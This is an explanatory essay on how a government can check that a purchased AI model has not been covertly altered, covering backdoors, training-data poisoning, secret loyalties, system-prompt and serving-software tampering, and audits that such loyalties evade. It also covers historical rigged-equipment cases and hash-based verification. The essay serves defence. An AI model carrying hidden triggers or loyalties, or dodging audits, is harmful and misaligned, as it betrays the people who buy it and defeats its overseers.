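# How a government could verify that a vendor's AI model has not been covertly altered for its use

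## What it means for a vendor to alter a model for one government

Governments buy large language models, systems that read and write text and computer code, from a small number of companies, and few governments could build an equivalent. They therefore rely on the vendor to deliver the same model that outside testers examined and that other customers use. A targeted alteration is a covert change that affects one customer. Either that customer receives a different model, or everyone receives the same model and it behaves differently when that customer uses it. In an earlier case of covert alteration, the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world while American and West German intelligence secretly owned it. A language model is harder to inspect than a cipher machine because nobody, including its maker, can determine everything it will do by examining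 the finished product.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on covert changes to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees reported using AI daily or several times a week. They also put the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts at $4.3 billion in August 2023, up from $269 million a year earlier.

Suppose a country's foreign ministry buys a model from a vendor abroad. Its programmers use the model to write and review code for internal systems, including the one that carries diplomatic cables. Its analysts use it to summarise reports and draft briefings, some of them about negotiations with the vendor's home country. Whoever covertly altered the model could exploit either use. A small flaw in the cable system's code might let an intruder in, and a briefing that omits one awkward fact might weaken the ministry's negotiating position.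 Both would look much like ordinary mistakes.

### The parts of a deployed model

What the ministry calls "the model" is several things working together, and a change can enter at any of them.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. A training program sets them by feeding the model huge amounts of text, comparing its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Anyone who influences the text can therefore influence the weights. Banerjee and Aarne recount that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on) in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The leading commercial models are much larger, but the number of documents needed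 barely grew with size.

Someone with access to the model's files can also edit its weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as a lesser threat because crude edits leave traces. Deleted weights show up as zeros, and random noise makes the model's predictions abruptly worse than expected from the developer's saved records. The ministry does not hold those records, so it is less able to detect such edits. Some edits are also more subtle. According to a November 2026 TechRadar article, *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by modifying a handful of dormant neurons, the small computing units inside the model.

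Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. Vendors use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, or to adapt a general model to a speciality such as law. It changes the same weights as the initial training, but uses far less data. Most of that data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with it, but Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less strictly than text from the public internet. Fine-tuning also often starts from other people's work. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands.

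The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. A legitimate prompt might tell the model to answer in formal French and cite the visa code. The operator could also add a sentence telling the model to play down a certain subject, then delete it an hour later, without changing the model's weights.

Serving software is the ordinary program that runs the model. It loads the weights onto chips, passes in the user's text, assembles the answer, applies filters and keeps logs. It could also send one account's requests to a different model, or rewrite the answers before the user sees them. Tampering of this kind is conventional malware, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional scanning as the first defence against it. The software and the weights are not fully separate, though,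 because an attacker can hide malicious code in a model file that runs when the file is loaded.

### Three forms of supply

How much of this the ministry can inspect depends on where the model runs.

| Form of supply | Who runs the machines | What the buyer can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own servers | The vendor | Its own requests and the answers |
| Government-only cloud | The vendor or a cloud company, in facilities reserved for government customers | Requests and answers, plus whatever logs and software records the contract grants; usually not the weights |
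| Weights on the buyer's machines | The buyer | Weights, system prompt, serving software and the model's internal activity |

When the model runs on the vendor's servers, the ministry sends it requests through an API, a channel that lets one program call another, and can carry out only a black-box audit, which examines inputs and outputs. This rules out tools that need the model's files, such as the backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The vendor also knows which requests come from the ministry, because each one is tied to the ministry's account.

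A government-only cloud keeps outsiders away from the ministry's data, which is the main reason to pay for one, but it does little to reveal what the model contains. It also routinely puts the ministry's copy in a physically separate installation, so other customers' good experience with the vendor's model is weaker evidence about that copy than it would be on a shared service.

A government that holds the weights can run a white-box audit, in which examiners inspect the weights directly and watch the model's internal activity. Holding them also stops the vendor from silently changing the model between updates. In Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argued that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She is largely right about the risk of data flowing back to a foreign company,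 but a backdoor trained into the weights moves with them to the ministry's own server.

### A separate copy or a common one

A vendor can route the ministry's requests to a separate copy of the model, with either different weights or the usual weights and a different system prompt. Anyone who could compare the ministry's version with the standard one would find the difference, and an employee who came across the extra files might ask what they were for. A difference alone does not prove wrongdoing, since vendors openly tune models for government work. The alteration is covert when the vendor delivers something other than what it described.

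With a common copy, every customer has the same files, and the attacker targets one government through a trigger, meaning an input or circumstance that switches on hidden behaviour. For the ministry, it might be the name of an internal project, the letterhead on its cables, or a combination of details that no test laboratory would think to reproduce. Comparing the ministry's copy with other customers' copies would not reveal the alteration, because they are identical. However, the attacker risks discovery, because thousands of other customers and researchers can probe the same weights, and someone other than the target may set off a loosely chosen trigger. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar point about a hypothetical backdoor aimed at American software in general, which the developer's own evaluations might catch if it activated too often.

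### Identity and content

An identity check tests whether the model in use is the one that somebody examined, while a content check tests whether the examined model contains hidden behaviour. Buyers easily confuse them because both seem to confirm that the buyer has "the right model".

The usual tool for an identity check is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. The ministry, or a third party, keeps a reference copy of the weights and compares its hash with that of the weights in use. A match means that nobody has swapped the file, but it does not show what the weights do. If somebody planted a backdoor before the vendor made the reference copy, both files contain it and the hashes still match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, recommends hashes and digital signatures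 for AI models. For details, it refers readers to its passage on training data, where it warns that such methods do not cover modifications made before publication.

The reverse failure is just as possible. Auditors could spend six months examining the reference copy and correctly conclude that it is clean, but their finding would not apply to the model the ministry uses if the vendor's server runs a different file when the ministry connects.

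The ministry therefore needs both an identity check and a content check. The identity check has to cover the system prompt and serving software as well as the weights, or a change can enter through the parts left out. It also has to use a reference copy that the vendor could not tailor to the ministry. If the vendor supplies an altered model together with that model's hash, the two will match. A hash that the vendor has published to all its customers is much better, because a model altered only for the ministry would not match it. An attacker would then have to alter the copy that every customer receives, which only a content check can address.

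### Who might make the change

The vendor has the easiest access, since it controls every part of the system until delivery, and afterwards too if it runs the servers. It might alter the model for its own commercial or political ends, or because a state with legal power over it compels it to, perhaps while forbidding it to tell the customer. A joint report by the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes the developers of Chinese models as increasingly companies that "answer to Beijing". A ministry in a third country could reasonably ask whether American developers answer to Washington.

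An insider may act without the company's knowledge, whether as a recruit of a foreign intelligence service, out of belief in a cause, or because of a grudge. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An outsider can break in and replace the legitimate weights with a poisoned set, or can poison public data and hope that the developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne call the latter approach "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell whether the material will survive filtering.

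An alteration may also come from a supplier further up the chain. Many products start from another company's model, and *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide such dependencies. An honest vendor might therefore pass on an alteration unknowingly. How much of an alteration carries over varies. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model's political censorship did not carry over. The test covered only one pair of models, and training on another model's outputs is a looser connection than building directly on its weights.

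Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They also list terrorist organisations, which they expect to manage only crude poisoning, and AI systems with goals of their own that might tamper with the training of their successors. They wrote with the American government and American developers in mind, so they mostly treat the AI company as the victim, except in the passage on executives. A foreign buyer cannot assume that the vendor is a victim. The vendor's hashes, access logs and training records are the best evidence available if an intruder altered the model, but they are less trustworthy if the vendor altered it, because the vendor supplies them.

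### From degraded performance to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. Sabotage that affects every user is fairly easy to notice because standard tests of ability show the drop. They consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of subversion because it appears consistently, so an evaluator can find it by asking many questions on sensitive topics, though evaluators would still have to agree on what counts as neutral. Both judgments are weaker when the change is targeted, because a model that slants its briefings only for one ministry will look balanced to every evaluator elsewhere.

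A backdoor makes a model behave in a certain way when a trigger appears in its input, and the attacker chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. In the ministry's case, the model might write sound code except in files that mention the cable system, where it would leave a flaw in the login check.

A secret loyalty has no such fixed pairing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The attacker chooses the beneficiary, and the model determines when and how to help. A model loyal to the vendor's home government might weaken an access control one day, drop a sentence from a briefing a month later, and work as expected the rest of the time. An examiner therefore has no single trigger or bad output to look for.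 The same paper points out one advantage for the defender, which is that a loyalty must have a beneficiary and a ministry can list plausible candidates.

Banerjee and Aarne draw the distinction mainly by how capable the model is, since the method of planting may be identical, and they judged that current models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes later experiments on a more modest version, in which researchers trained secretly loyal models of three sizes and tested a range of black-box auditing techniques on them. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model favoured, but detection stayed low overall. These were narrow loyalties in test models, far less capable than an agent that plans for years, but they were enough to defeat the kind of audit available to a customer who uses a model on the vendor's servers.

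### How much evidence there is

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a vendor deliberately altering an AI model for a government that bought it. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that nobody had ever established with solid evidence the broader claim that Chinese models contain backdoors for extracting users' information. But the House Committee on Homeland Security found in November that such models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its report has a classified annex, so the public record may be incomplete. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because the tools for finding one are still weak.

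Some related cases are confirmed. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories from which the Chinese company DeepSeek drew training data, which gave users a way around the safety limits of its R1 model. The researcher acted alone, from outside the company, and did not target a particular customer. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one, but the measured difference does not show that anyone intended it.

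The clearest official document on secretly treating customers differently is American. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) advises American developers to "subtly alter responses" for customers they suspect of distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers, so that the copied answers are less valuable. The advice concerns companies suspected of breaking the terms of use, not governments, and the document does not show that any developer has followed it. But it treats it as practical for a vendor, on its own servers, to give one set of accounts slightly different answers without telling the people who receive them. The ministry would have no easy way to notice this.

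## Rigged cipher machines and telephone switches sold to states

Governments have bought or relied on compromised equipment before, and three cases are fairly well documented. The owners of Crypto AG rigged the company's cipher machines themselves. In Athens, unknown intruders altered telephone exchanges supplied by the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. At the American firm Juniper Networks, unknown intruders altered a firewall's software, which Juniper then shipped to its customers.

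### How Crypto AG came to sell two kinds of machine

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune in the Second World War from the M-209, a hand-cranked cipher machine. An American factory built about 140,000 of them for the US Army. After the war he moved his business to Switzerland and developed a stronger machine, the CX-52. It worried American codebreakers because they had been reading the traffic of most countries that used his older models.

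William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist, proposed a deal to his friend Hagelin. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation that draws on leaked CIA and German histories, reports that they shook hands on it at a dinner in Washington in 1951. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved and older, weaker ones to everyone else, in return for up to $700,000. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a longer technical history that draws on the same documents, reports that American officials rejected Friedman's proposals in 1950 and 1951 and that nobody put the deal in writing, but that Hagelin acted as if they had agreed. He passed on details of his customers and sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The CIA signed a licensing agreement with him in 1960.

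Until then the arrangement had mostly kept good machines away from certain buyers. In 1963 the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, agreed to go further and rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would learn different ideas of how to use the machines securely. A government could own a sound machine and still make its messages readable to codebreakers by following the instructions.

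Electronics offered a better opportunity, because Crypto AG had little experience of designing electronic ciphers and needed outside help. The new machines used shift registers, which are rows of bits, each a one or a zero. At every step the row moves along one place, the bit at the end becomes output, and the circuit fills the empty place at the other end with a sum of bits from selected positions. The sender adds the output stream to the message, and a receiver with the same key generates the same stream and removes it to recover the message.

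The contents of the register determine everything that follows, so the stream must eventually repeat. A simple 16-bit register can run for 65,535 steps before it repeats if the designer chooses the positions well, and for far fewer if not. When two passages are encrypted with the same stretch of stream, an eavesdropper can subtract one from the other. This cancels out the stream and leaves the two messages mixed together, which codebreakers can often separate. Real machines combined registers in more complicated ways, and the NSA's Peter Jenks realised that this complexity could hide a flaw. A circuit could appear to produce an endless random stream while repeating soon enough for the NSA's computers to exploit. The NSA designed the inner workings of Crypto AG's first electronic machine, the H-460, this way.

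In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each bought half of Crypto AG. Miller puts the price at about $5.75 million and Crypto Museum at 25 million Swiss francs, then about $7 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the buyers behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no public register named the owners. Only one member of the new board knew the CIA was involved. Siemens, the German engineering company, gave Crypto AG technical advice and could pose as its owner if anyone asked.

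From then on the company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. More than 120 countries bought its equipment. The partners first agreed that all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could have the secure version, but the NSA kept removing allies, including Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey, from the list despite German objections. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and estimated that it would have read 29% or less without the company. In the late 1980s it was reading 80 to 90% of the enciphered Iranian messages it intercepted.

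The closest parallel to a targeted alteration of an AI model involved Turkey and another manufacturer, Philips, which made a cipher machine called Aroflex exclusively for NATO. In the 1980s the NSA learned that Turkey planned to order extra units for its own diplomatic messages. The NSA, a Dutch intelligence service and Philips therefore produced a special version for Turkey, which looked like a genuine Aroflex but contained a modified form of a weaker civilian machine. Turkish engineers might have discovered this by comparing its circuits with those of a real NATO unit, but there is no sign that they did. A ministry could similarly compare its copy of a model with those of other customers.

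### What the customers' experts found

Several customers tested their machines and found weaknesses. By 1976 Italian and Egyptian experts had discovered that the H-460's cipher was weak, and they demanded an explanation. Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted an improved cipher, different for each customer. The NSA could still break the new cipher, though it needed more computing power. In 1978 Yugoslav experts showed two visiting Crypto AG employees how to break another of the company's products.

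The Argentine Navy found a flaw in the newer HC-500 series in June 1979. Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, had found the same flaw a few months earlier. He could break the cipher if he had 100 characters of a message in both plain and enciphered form. A codebreaker can often guess that much, since official messages tend to open with standard phrases. Crypto AG's chief executive flew to Buenos Aires and offered a repair that the NSA had already prepared, which for one model was three replacement memory chips. The Argentines accepted. They also wanted help reading their neighbours' messages and a promise that the company would not tell those neighbours about the flaw.

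These customers did what a careful buyer should do, but then made the mistake of taking the problem back to the vendor and trusting the repair. The vendor's owners also learned from each complaint what kind of test the next version would have to withstand.

Having learned from this, the owners installed Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as scientific adviser around 1980. He worked with NSA and German codebreakers on subtler weaknesses. Under the rules they adopted, which Miller quotes from the German history, rigged ciphers had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if anyone found the flaw, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". A statistical test counts features of the output, such as the balance of ones and zeros or the length of runs. It can expose a clumsy cipher, but it does not check for a pattern that only the designer knows. Widman's replacement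 for the HC-500 cipher, released in 1981, resisted even an advanced version of the attack that the Argentines had used, but Western agencies could still read it.

After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina concluded that its equipment had exposed its communications to Britain. Widman went to Buenos Aires and blamed an old voice scrambler. He assured officials that the main cipher machines were unbreakable, and they kept buying. Egypt did eventually switch suppliers, to the Austrian company Mils Electronic. According to Crypto Museum, Western intelligence controlled that firm too, although it is unclear how much this affected its products.

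Crypto AG's engineers usually noticed the weaknesses before customers did, because they could see the designs. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, fixed a weakness in machines that Syria used, and the NSA noticed when Syrian messages became unreadable. The company fired him in 1977. Mengia Caflisch, hired the following year, designed a cipher so strong that the NSA feared it would be unbreakable. The company had built fifty machines with the cipher before managers noticed, and it sold them to banks to keep them away from governments.

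After his dismissal, Frutiger, the firm's former head of research, told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and weakened the machines it exported. The police asked the Swiss army's signals office for help, and in 1982 the office obtained a suitable machine from a neighbouring state. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes what the engineers found after a year. The machine's logic circuit differed from the description in its user manual, but even with this discrepancy, the hardware and a specific accusation, they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

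### From Bühler's arrest to the Swiss inquiry

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, in Tehran. He did not know the machines he sold were rigged. Miller presents the arrest as Iran's response to old suspicions about the machines. President Reagan had strengthened those suspicions in 1986 when he revealed in a speech how much the United States knew about Libyan messages. Crypto Museum is more doubtful, because Iran's accusations included spying and bribery but not rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted a hostage to trade for an Iranian held in Switzerland.

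Bühler came home in January 1993, after the BND secretly provided $1 million for his release. Crypto AG dismissed him two months later, and he began telling journalists that the company's machines contained backdoors. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran resumed buying almost immediately. The affair unsettled the Germans, who sold their share to the CIA for about $17 million.

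The Swiss police questioned Bühler again in 1994, along with 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two people could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital and closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners. Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company and that it exported weak machines, but told the police that it had no evidence of foreign services behind the firm. The intelligence service was using the same weaknesses to read other countries' messages.

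The full story came out in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on the leaked histories. The CIA had sold off the company's assets in 2018. The histories reflect the views of the people who ran the operation, and the journalists published only excerpts. But GPDel obtained the CIA history separately and had no doubt that it was authentic, though it found errors in the passages about Switzerland. The governments that had bought the machines mostly kept quiet, and Swissinfo suggests this was because any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence.

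The Swiss inquiry concluded that Crypto AG had apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. It attributed much of this to the authorities' ability to inspect the equipment and influence its design, which it thought possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. The inquiry therefore considered it irresponsible for the federal government to buy encryption from abroad. But a domestic supplier was not enough by itself. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG (2020)* recounts that a second Swiss firm, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services.

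### The Athens wiretapping

The owners of Crypto AG controlled its cipher machines from the design stage onwards. In Athens, the manufacturer appears to have delivered uncompromised telephone switches, which someone altered while they were in use.

Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on Ericsson's AXE exchanges, the large computers that connect calls. Ericsson built them with some basic elements of a lawful interception feature, which lets an operator copy calls for the police, but the feature was switched off. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that an operator had to buy additional hardware, software and passwords for millions of dollars to use the feature, and that both companies said Vodafone had not done so.

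Intruders planted software that switched it on. The Register (2007) reports that they added 6,500 lines of code in PLEX, a specialist language for Ericsson exchanges. They needed to copy calls from selected phones to a set of "shadow" phones, and to return from time to time to update the list of targets. They also had to keep all this out of the logs and hide the software from Vodafone and Ericsson staff doing routine maintenance. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how they did this with a rootkit, software that alters a system so that its own administrators cannot see the intruder's work.

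The tapping began shortly before the Athens Olympics in August 2004 and continued until March 2005. The targets included the prime minister, the mayor of Athens, at least 100 other dignitaries and an employee of the American embassy. IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry* also lists military officers, human rights activists, journalists and Arab businessmen. The network worked normally for everyone else, and the targets' calls went through as usual.

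No acceptance test could have found the rogue software if it arrived after delivery. A thorough test might have led the operator to question why the exchanges contained an interception feature it had not bought. Spinellis, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, cites the security researcher Matt Blaze, who saw the affair as evidence that such built-in features attract abuse. Spinellis also found the operator's logging and procedures severely lacking.

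The operation came to light through a seemingly unrelated fault that stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone referred the problem to Ericsson, and investigators found the foreign code. Vodafone then damaged the inquiry by removing the rogue software instead of watching who used it, and by losing crucial log data and the visitor books of one exchange. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say whether the intruders had broken in from outside or had help from an insider. A Greek company had done much of the development work for AXE, so the necessary skills existed locally, but this does not identify the intruders.

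### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

Secure communication depends on random numbers. When two firewalls set up a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link across the internet, they send some random numbers openly and use others to make secret keys. If both come from the same generator, anyone who can work out its internal state from the public numbers can predict the secret ones.

Dual_EC is a generator that the American standards agency NIST published in an official standard. It uses points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times, so 3*Q* is *Q* + *Q* + *Q*. Computers can quickly multiply a point by an enormous number, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the result.

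The generator keeps a secret number *s*, its state, and uses two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*. Writing x(…) for the horizontal coordinate of a point, each step does two things:

- output = x(*sQ*), with a few leading bits removed
- next state = x(*sP*)

Without further information, an observer who sees the output learns nothing useful about the next state. But some number *d* always exists for which *P* = *dQ*, and someone may know it. In that case

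*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*).

The output reveals most of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ*. The observer reconstructs the point and multiplies it by *d* to get *sP*. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* is the next state, from which the observer can compute every later number.

The same relation holds for ordinary numbers. Let *Q* be 3 and *P* be 15, so that *d* is 5. If the state is 4, the output is 4 × 3 = 12 and the next state is 4 × 15 = 60. Someone who knows *d* can multiply the output, 12, by 5 to get 60. Anyone could find *d* here by dividing 15 by 3, but nobody can do the equivalent division on the curve. A designer can still know *d* by choosing it first and using it to calculate one point from the other.

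The observer can easily recover the missing bits by trying every possibility. The common version of the generator removes 16 bits of a 256-bit coordinate, so there are at most 65,536 candidates, and the observer keeps the one that correctly predicts the next output. A coordinate fits two mirror-image points, but both lead to the same next state.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers then at Microsoft, publicised this weakness in 2007. They could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone held *d*, because the two points look the same whether or not someone knows it.

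Juniper used Dual_EC in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, and described two safeguards: it had generated its own point *Q*, and it passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator so that no outsider would see the raw numbers. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS. The code had created two vulnerabilities. The security firm Rapid7 found that one was a fixed password with which anyone could log in as an administrator (The Register, 2015). *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) showed that, in the other, somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point, and whoever knew the matching *d* could decrypt VPN traffic just by listening to it.

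The second generator should have prevented this, but Willem Pinckaers, an independent researcher, found that an error in the code meant to connect the two caused the firewall to give out raw Dual_EC output. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) that about 30 bytes of this output was enough to predict all later numbers. He added that the error was in versions from both before and after the unauthorised change. Customers using the earlier versions therefore depended on Juniper's assurance about how it had chosen its own *Q*.

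The change was hard to notice because it replaced only a few constants in a large program. The firewall still encrypted and decrypted correctly, and its random numbers would have passed a statistical test. Checking the download against Juniper's official hash would not have revealed the change, since the official release contained it. Outsiders worked out what had happened only after Juniper issued a patch, which let them compare the altered version with the repaired one. Checkoway and colleagues could not identify the intruders.

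### What carries over to AI models

A cipher's specification determines exactly one correct output for a given key and message, so an engineer can build a second version from the published description and compare the two outputs bit by bit. This is how the Swiss army's engineers noticed that the circuit did not match the manual. Language models have no such specification. When the foreign ministry asks for a summary of a negotiating position, many different answers are acceptable, and no document lists the facts the model must include. The ministry can set partial rules, for example that code for the cable system must not contain a known type of flaw, but it can check them only on the cases it tries.

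Even for ciphers, a specification was not enough protection, because the weakness in Dual_EC was in the official standard itself. But cipher experts could study the design separately from the device, which is how they found the weakness. The closest thing a model has to a design is its architecture and training code, and these do not determine most of what the finished weights will do.

Rigged ciphers also weakened every message they encrypted, so Argentina's experts could find the flaw in the HC-500 using ordinary messages. A backdoor in a model might act only when triggered, so the ministry could examine millions of normal answers without seeing anything wrong. The Athens software is a closer match because it acted only on calls involving selected phones. But it had to copy each of those calls to another phone, which better monitoring might have caught. Network monitoring would not detect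 a model leaving a fact out of a briefing.

A rigged cipher machine could do harm only by making messages readable, and the attacker still had to intercept them. An altered model does harm through the code and briefings it produces, so the ministry has some protections that a cipher user lacked. The ministry can have a second person review important code, or ask another vendor's model to summarise the same documents. Egypt's experience with Mils Electronic is a reason to check who is behind the second vendor.

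The owners' rule that a flaw should look like a human error suits AI models even better than cipher machines, because models routinely make mistakes. A vendor confronted with insecure code could plausibly call it an ordinary failure and offer a new version. Like Argentina in 1979, the ministry would then be relying on a repair from the vendor it suspected. It would need to test the new version as if it were a new product.

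A large customer base is weak evidence of safety. Andreas Linde, who bought Crypto AG's international business in 2018, told Miller that its many government customers had reassured him because he assumed they had tested the products thoroughly. Some had, but they did not share their findings, and customers with the rigged version could learn little from customers with the secure one. Many users offer better protection when they all receive the same model weights and publish what they find.

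The Athens case is most relevant to models that run on the vendor's servers. The serving software may already be able to log, redirect or add to a customer's requests for legitimate reasons, so an intruder would only have to use these existing functions unnoticed. The ministry should ask which of these functions exist, including those it has not bought. It should also ask who can turn them on and whether that person can tamper with the resulting log. Juniper's second generator suggests also checking that a promised safeguard is actually running.

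The choice of *Q* may be the most useful comparison. Nobody can tell by inspecting a point whether its author knows *d*, but the author can remove the doubt by deriving the point from a public text through a fixed, published procedure, which leaves no opportunity to choose *d* first. Models may need similar evidence of how they were trained, particularly since mathematical results show that some backdoors in models cannot be detected by examination. However, a training run is far harder to document and repeat than the derivation of one point.

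Employees were an important safeguard at Crypto AG. Spörndli and Caflisch recognised weak ciphers because they could read the designs and knew what a strong one looked like. An engineer at an AI company cannot read a model's weights this way to find a backdoor. People who see the training data, code and access records would be best placed to notice one, and an attacker inside the company would try to keep that group small. Outside inspectors, such as those who later examined Huawei's telecoms equipment for Britain, face the same limitation when they examine weights instead of software.

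Public research eventually made the Crypto AG operation harder to sustain. Crypto Museum reports that by the late 1980s the NSA expected it would become harder to design exploitable ciphers that could survive academic scrutiny. Governments could later use published ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which researchers around the world had tried to break, instead of trusting a manufacturer's secret design. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders attack it in a similar way, but tests for hidden behaviour are not yet nearly as dependable as tests for ciphers.

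## Proving which weights are running

How the ministry can check a model's identity depends on where the model runs. If the ministry holds the weights, it can compare files. If the vendor runs the model, the ministry must either get signed evidence from the vendor's hardware or statistically compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy.

### Hashes and signatures

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about 140 gigabytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An ordinary server can hash 140 gigabytes in a few minutes.

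Vendors usually split a model this large into dozens of files, so the ministry needs a manifest that lists every file and its hash. The manifest should also cover the small files that come with the weights. One of these, the tokenizer, divides text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Another sets out how the system prompt and the user's messages fit together. Changing either file can alter the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

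Someone who can replace the files on a download server may be able to replace the manifest too. To guard against this, the vendor can digitally sign the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the manifest. It offers no protection if the vendor signs a manifest for an altered model, or if a thief has the key.

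A vendor can also sign statements about how it made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes tying claims about training data, code and security scans to the hash of the finished file, so that nobody can present one model's paperwork with another model. The buyer's system would check the claims and then admit, quarantine or block the model. The proposal is a design with a test plan, and a signed claim can still be false. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance led by Australia, recommends the simpler practice of keeping a registry of the exact model versions the organisation has verified, tested and approved.

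### Why honest copies fail to match

Many operators quantise a model before running it, which means rounding each weight so that it needs fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 140-gigabyte model to about 35 gigabytes. The quantised model usually behaves much like the original, but its hash is completely different. Converting the weights to another file format, or dividing them differently among chips, also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps its value.

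Compression and tampering can both cause a hash mismatch, so a vendor caught running an altered copy could claim that it was only compressed. If the vendor publishes the conversion program, and the program always gives the same output for the same input, the ministry can test that claim by running the program on the reference copy and comparing the result with the file in use. If only the file format has changed, the ministry can hash the weights in an agreed order instead of hashing the files.

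A vendor that keeps its weights secret cannot let the ministry do this. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an alternative in which the vendor compresses the model inside a protected machine, which then signs evidence of which file went in and which came out. The ministry should still ask auditors to examine the compressed version, because compression rounds billions of weights and can change some of the model's answers.

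### A public log of released hashes

A public log makes it harder for the vendor to send the ministry an altered model with a matching manifest. The vendor enters the hash of every release in a list that anyone can read and that the operator can only add to. Sigstore, the open-source signing service that Tan and colleagues use in their design, keeps such a log.

The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. Changing or deleting an old entry would change the root. To prove that a particular entry is in a log of a million, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. The operator could still show one version of the log to the ministry and another to everyone else, so customers and independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

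Suppose the vendor releases a new version to 3,000 customers and logs one manifest for it. If it has given the ministry different weights, the hash of the ministry's files will not be in the log, and the ministry can discover this in minutes. The vendor could log the ministry's weights too, but then the public would see that one release has two sets of weights and could ask why.

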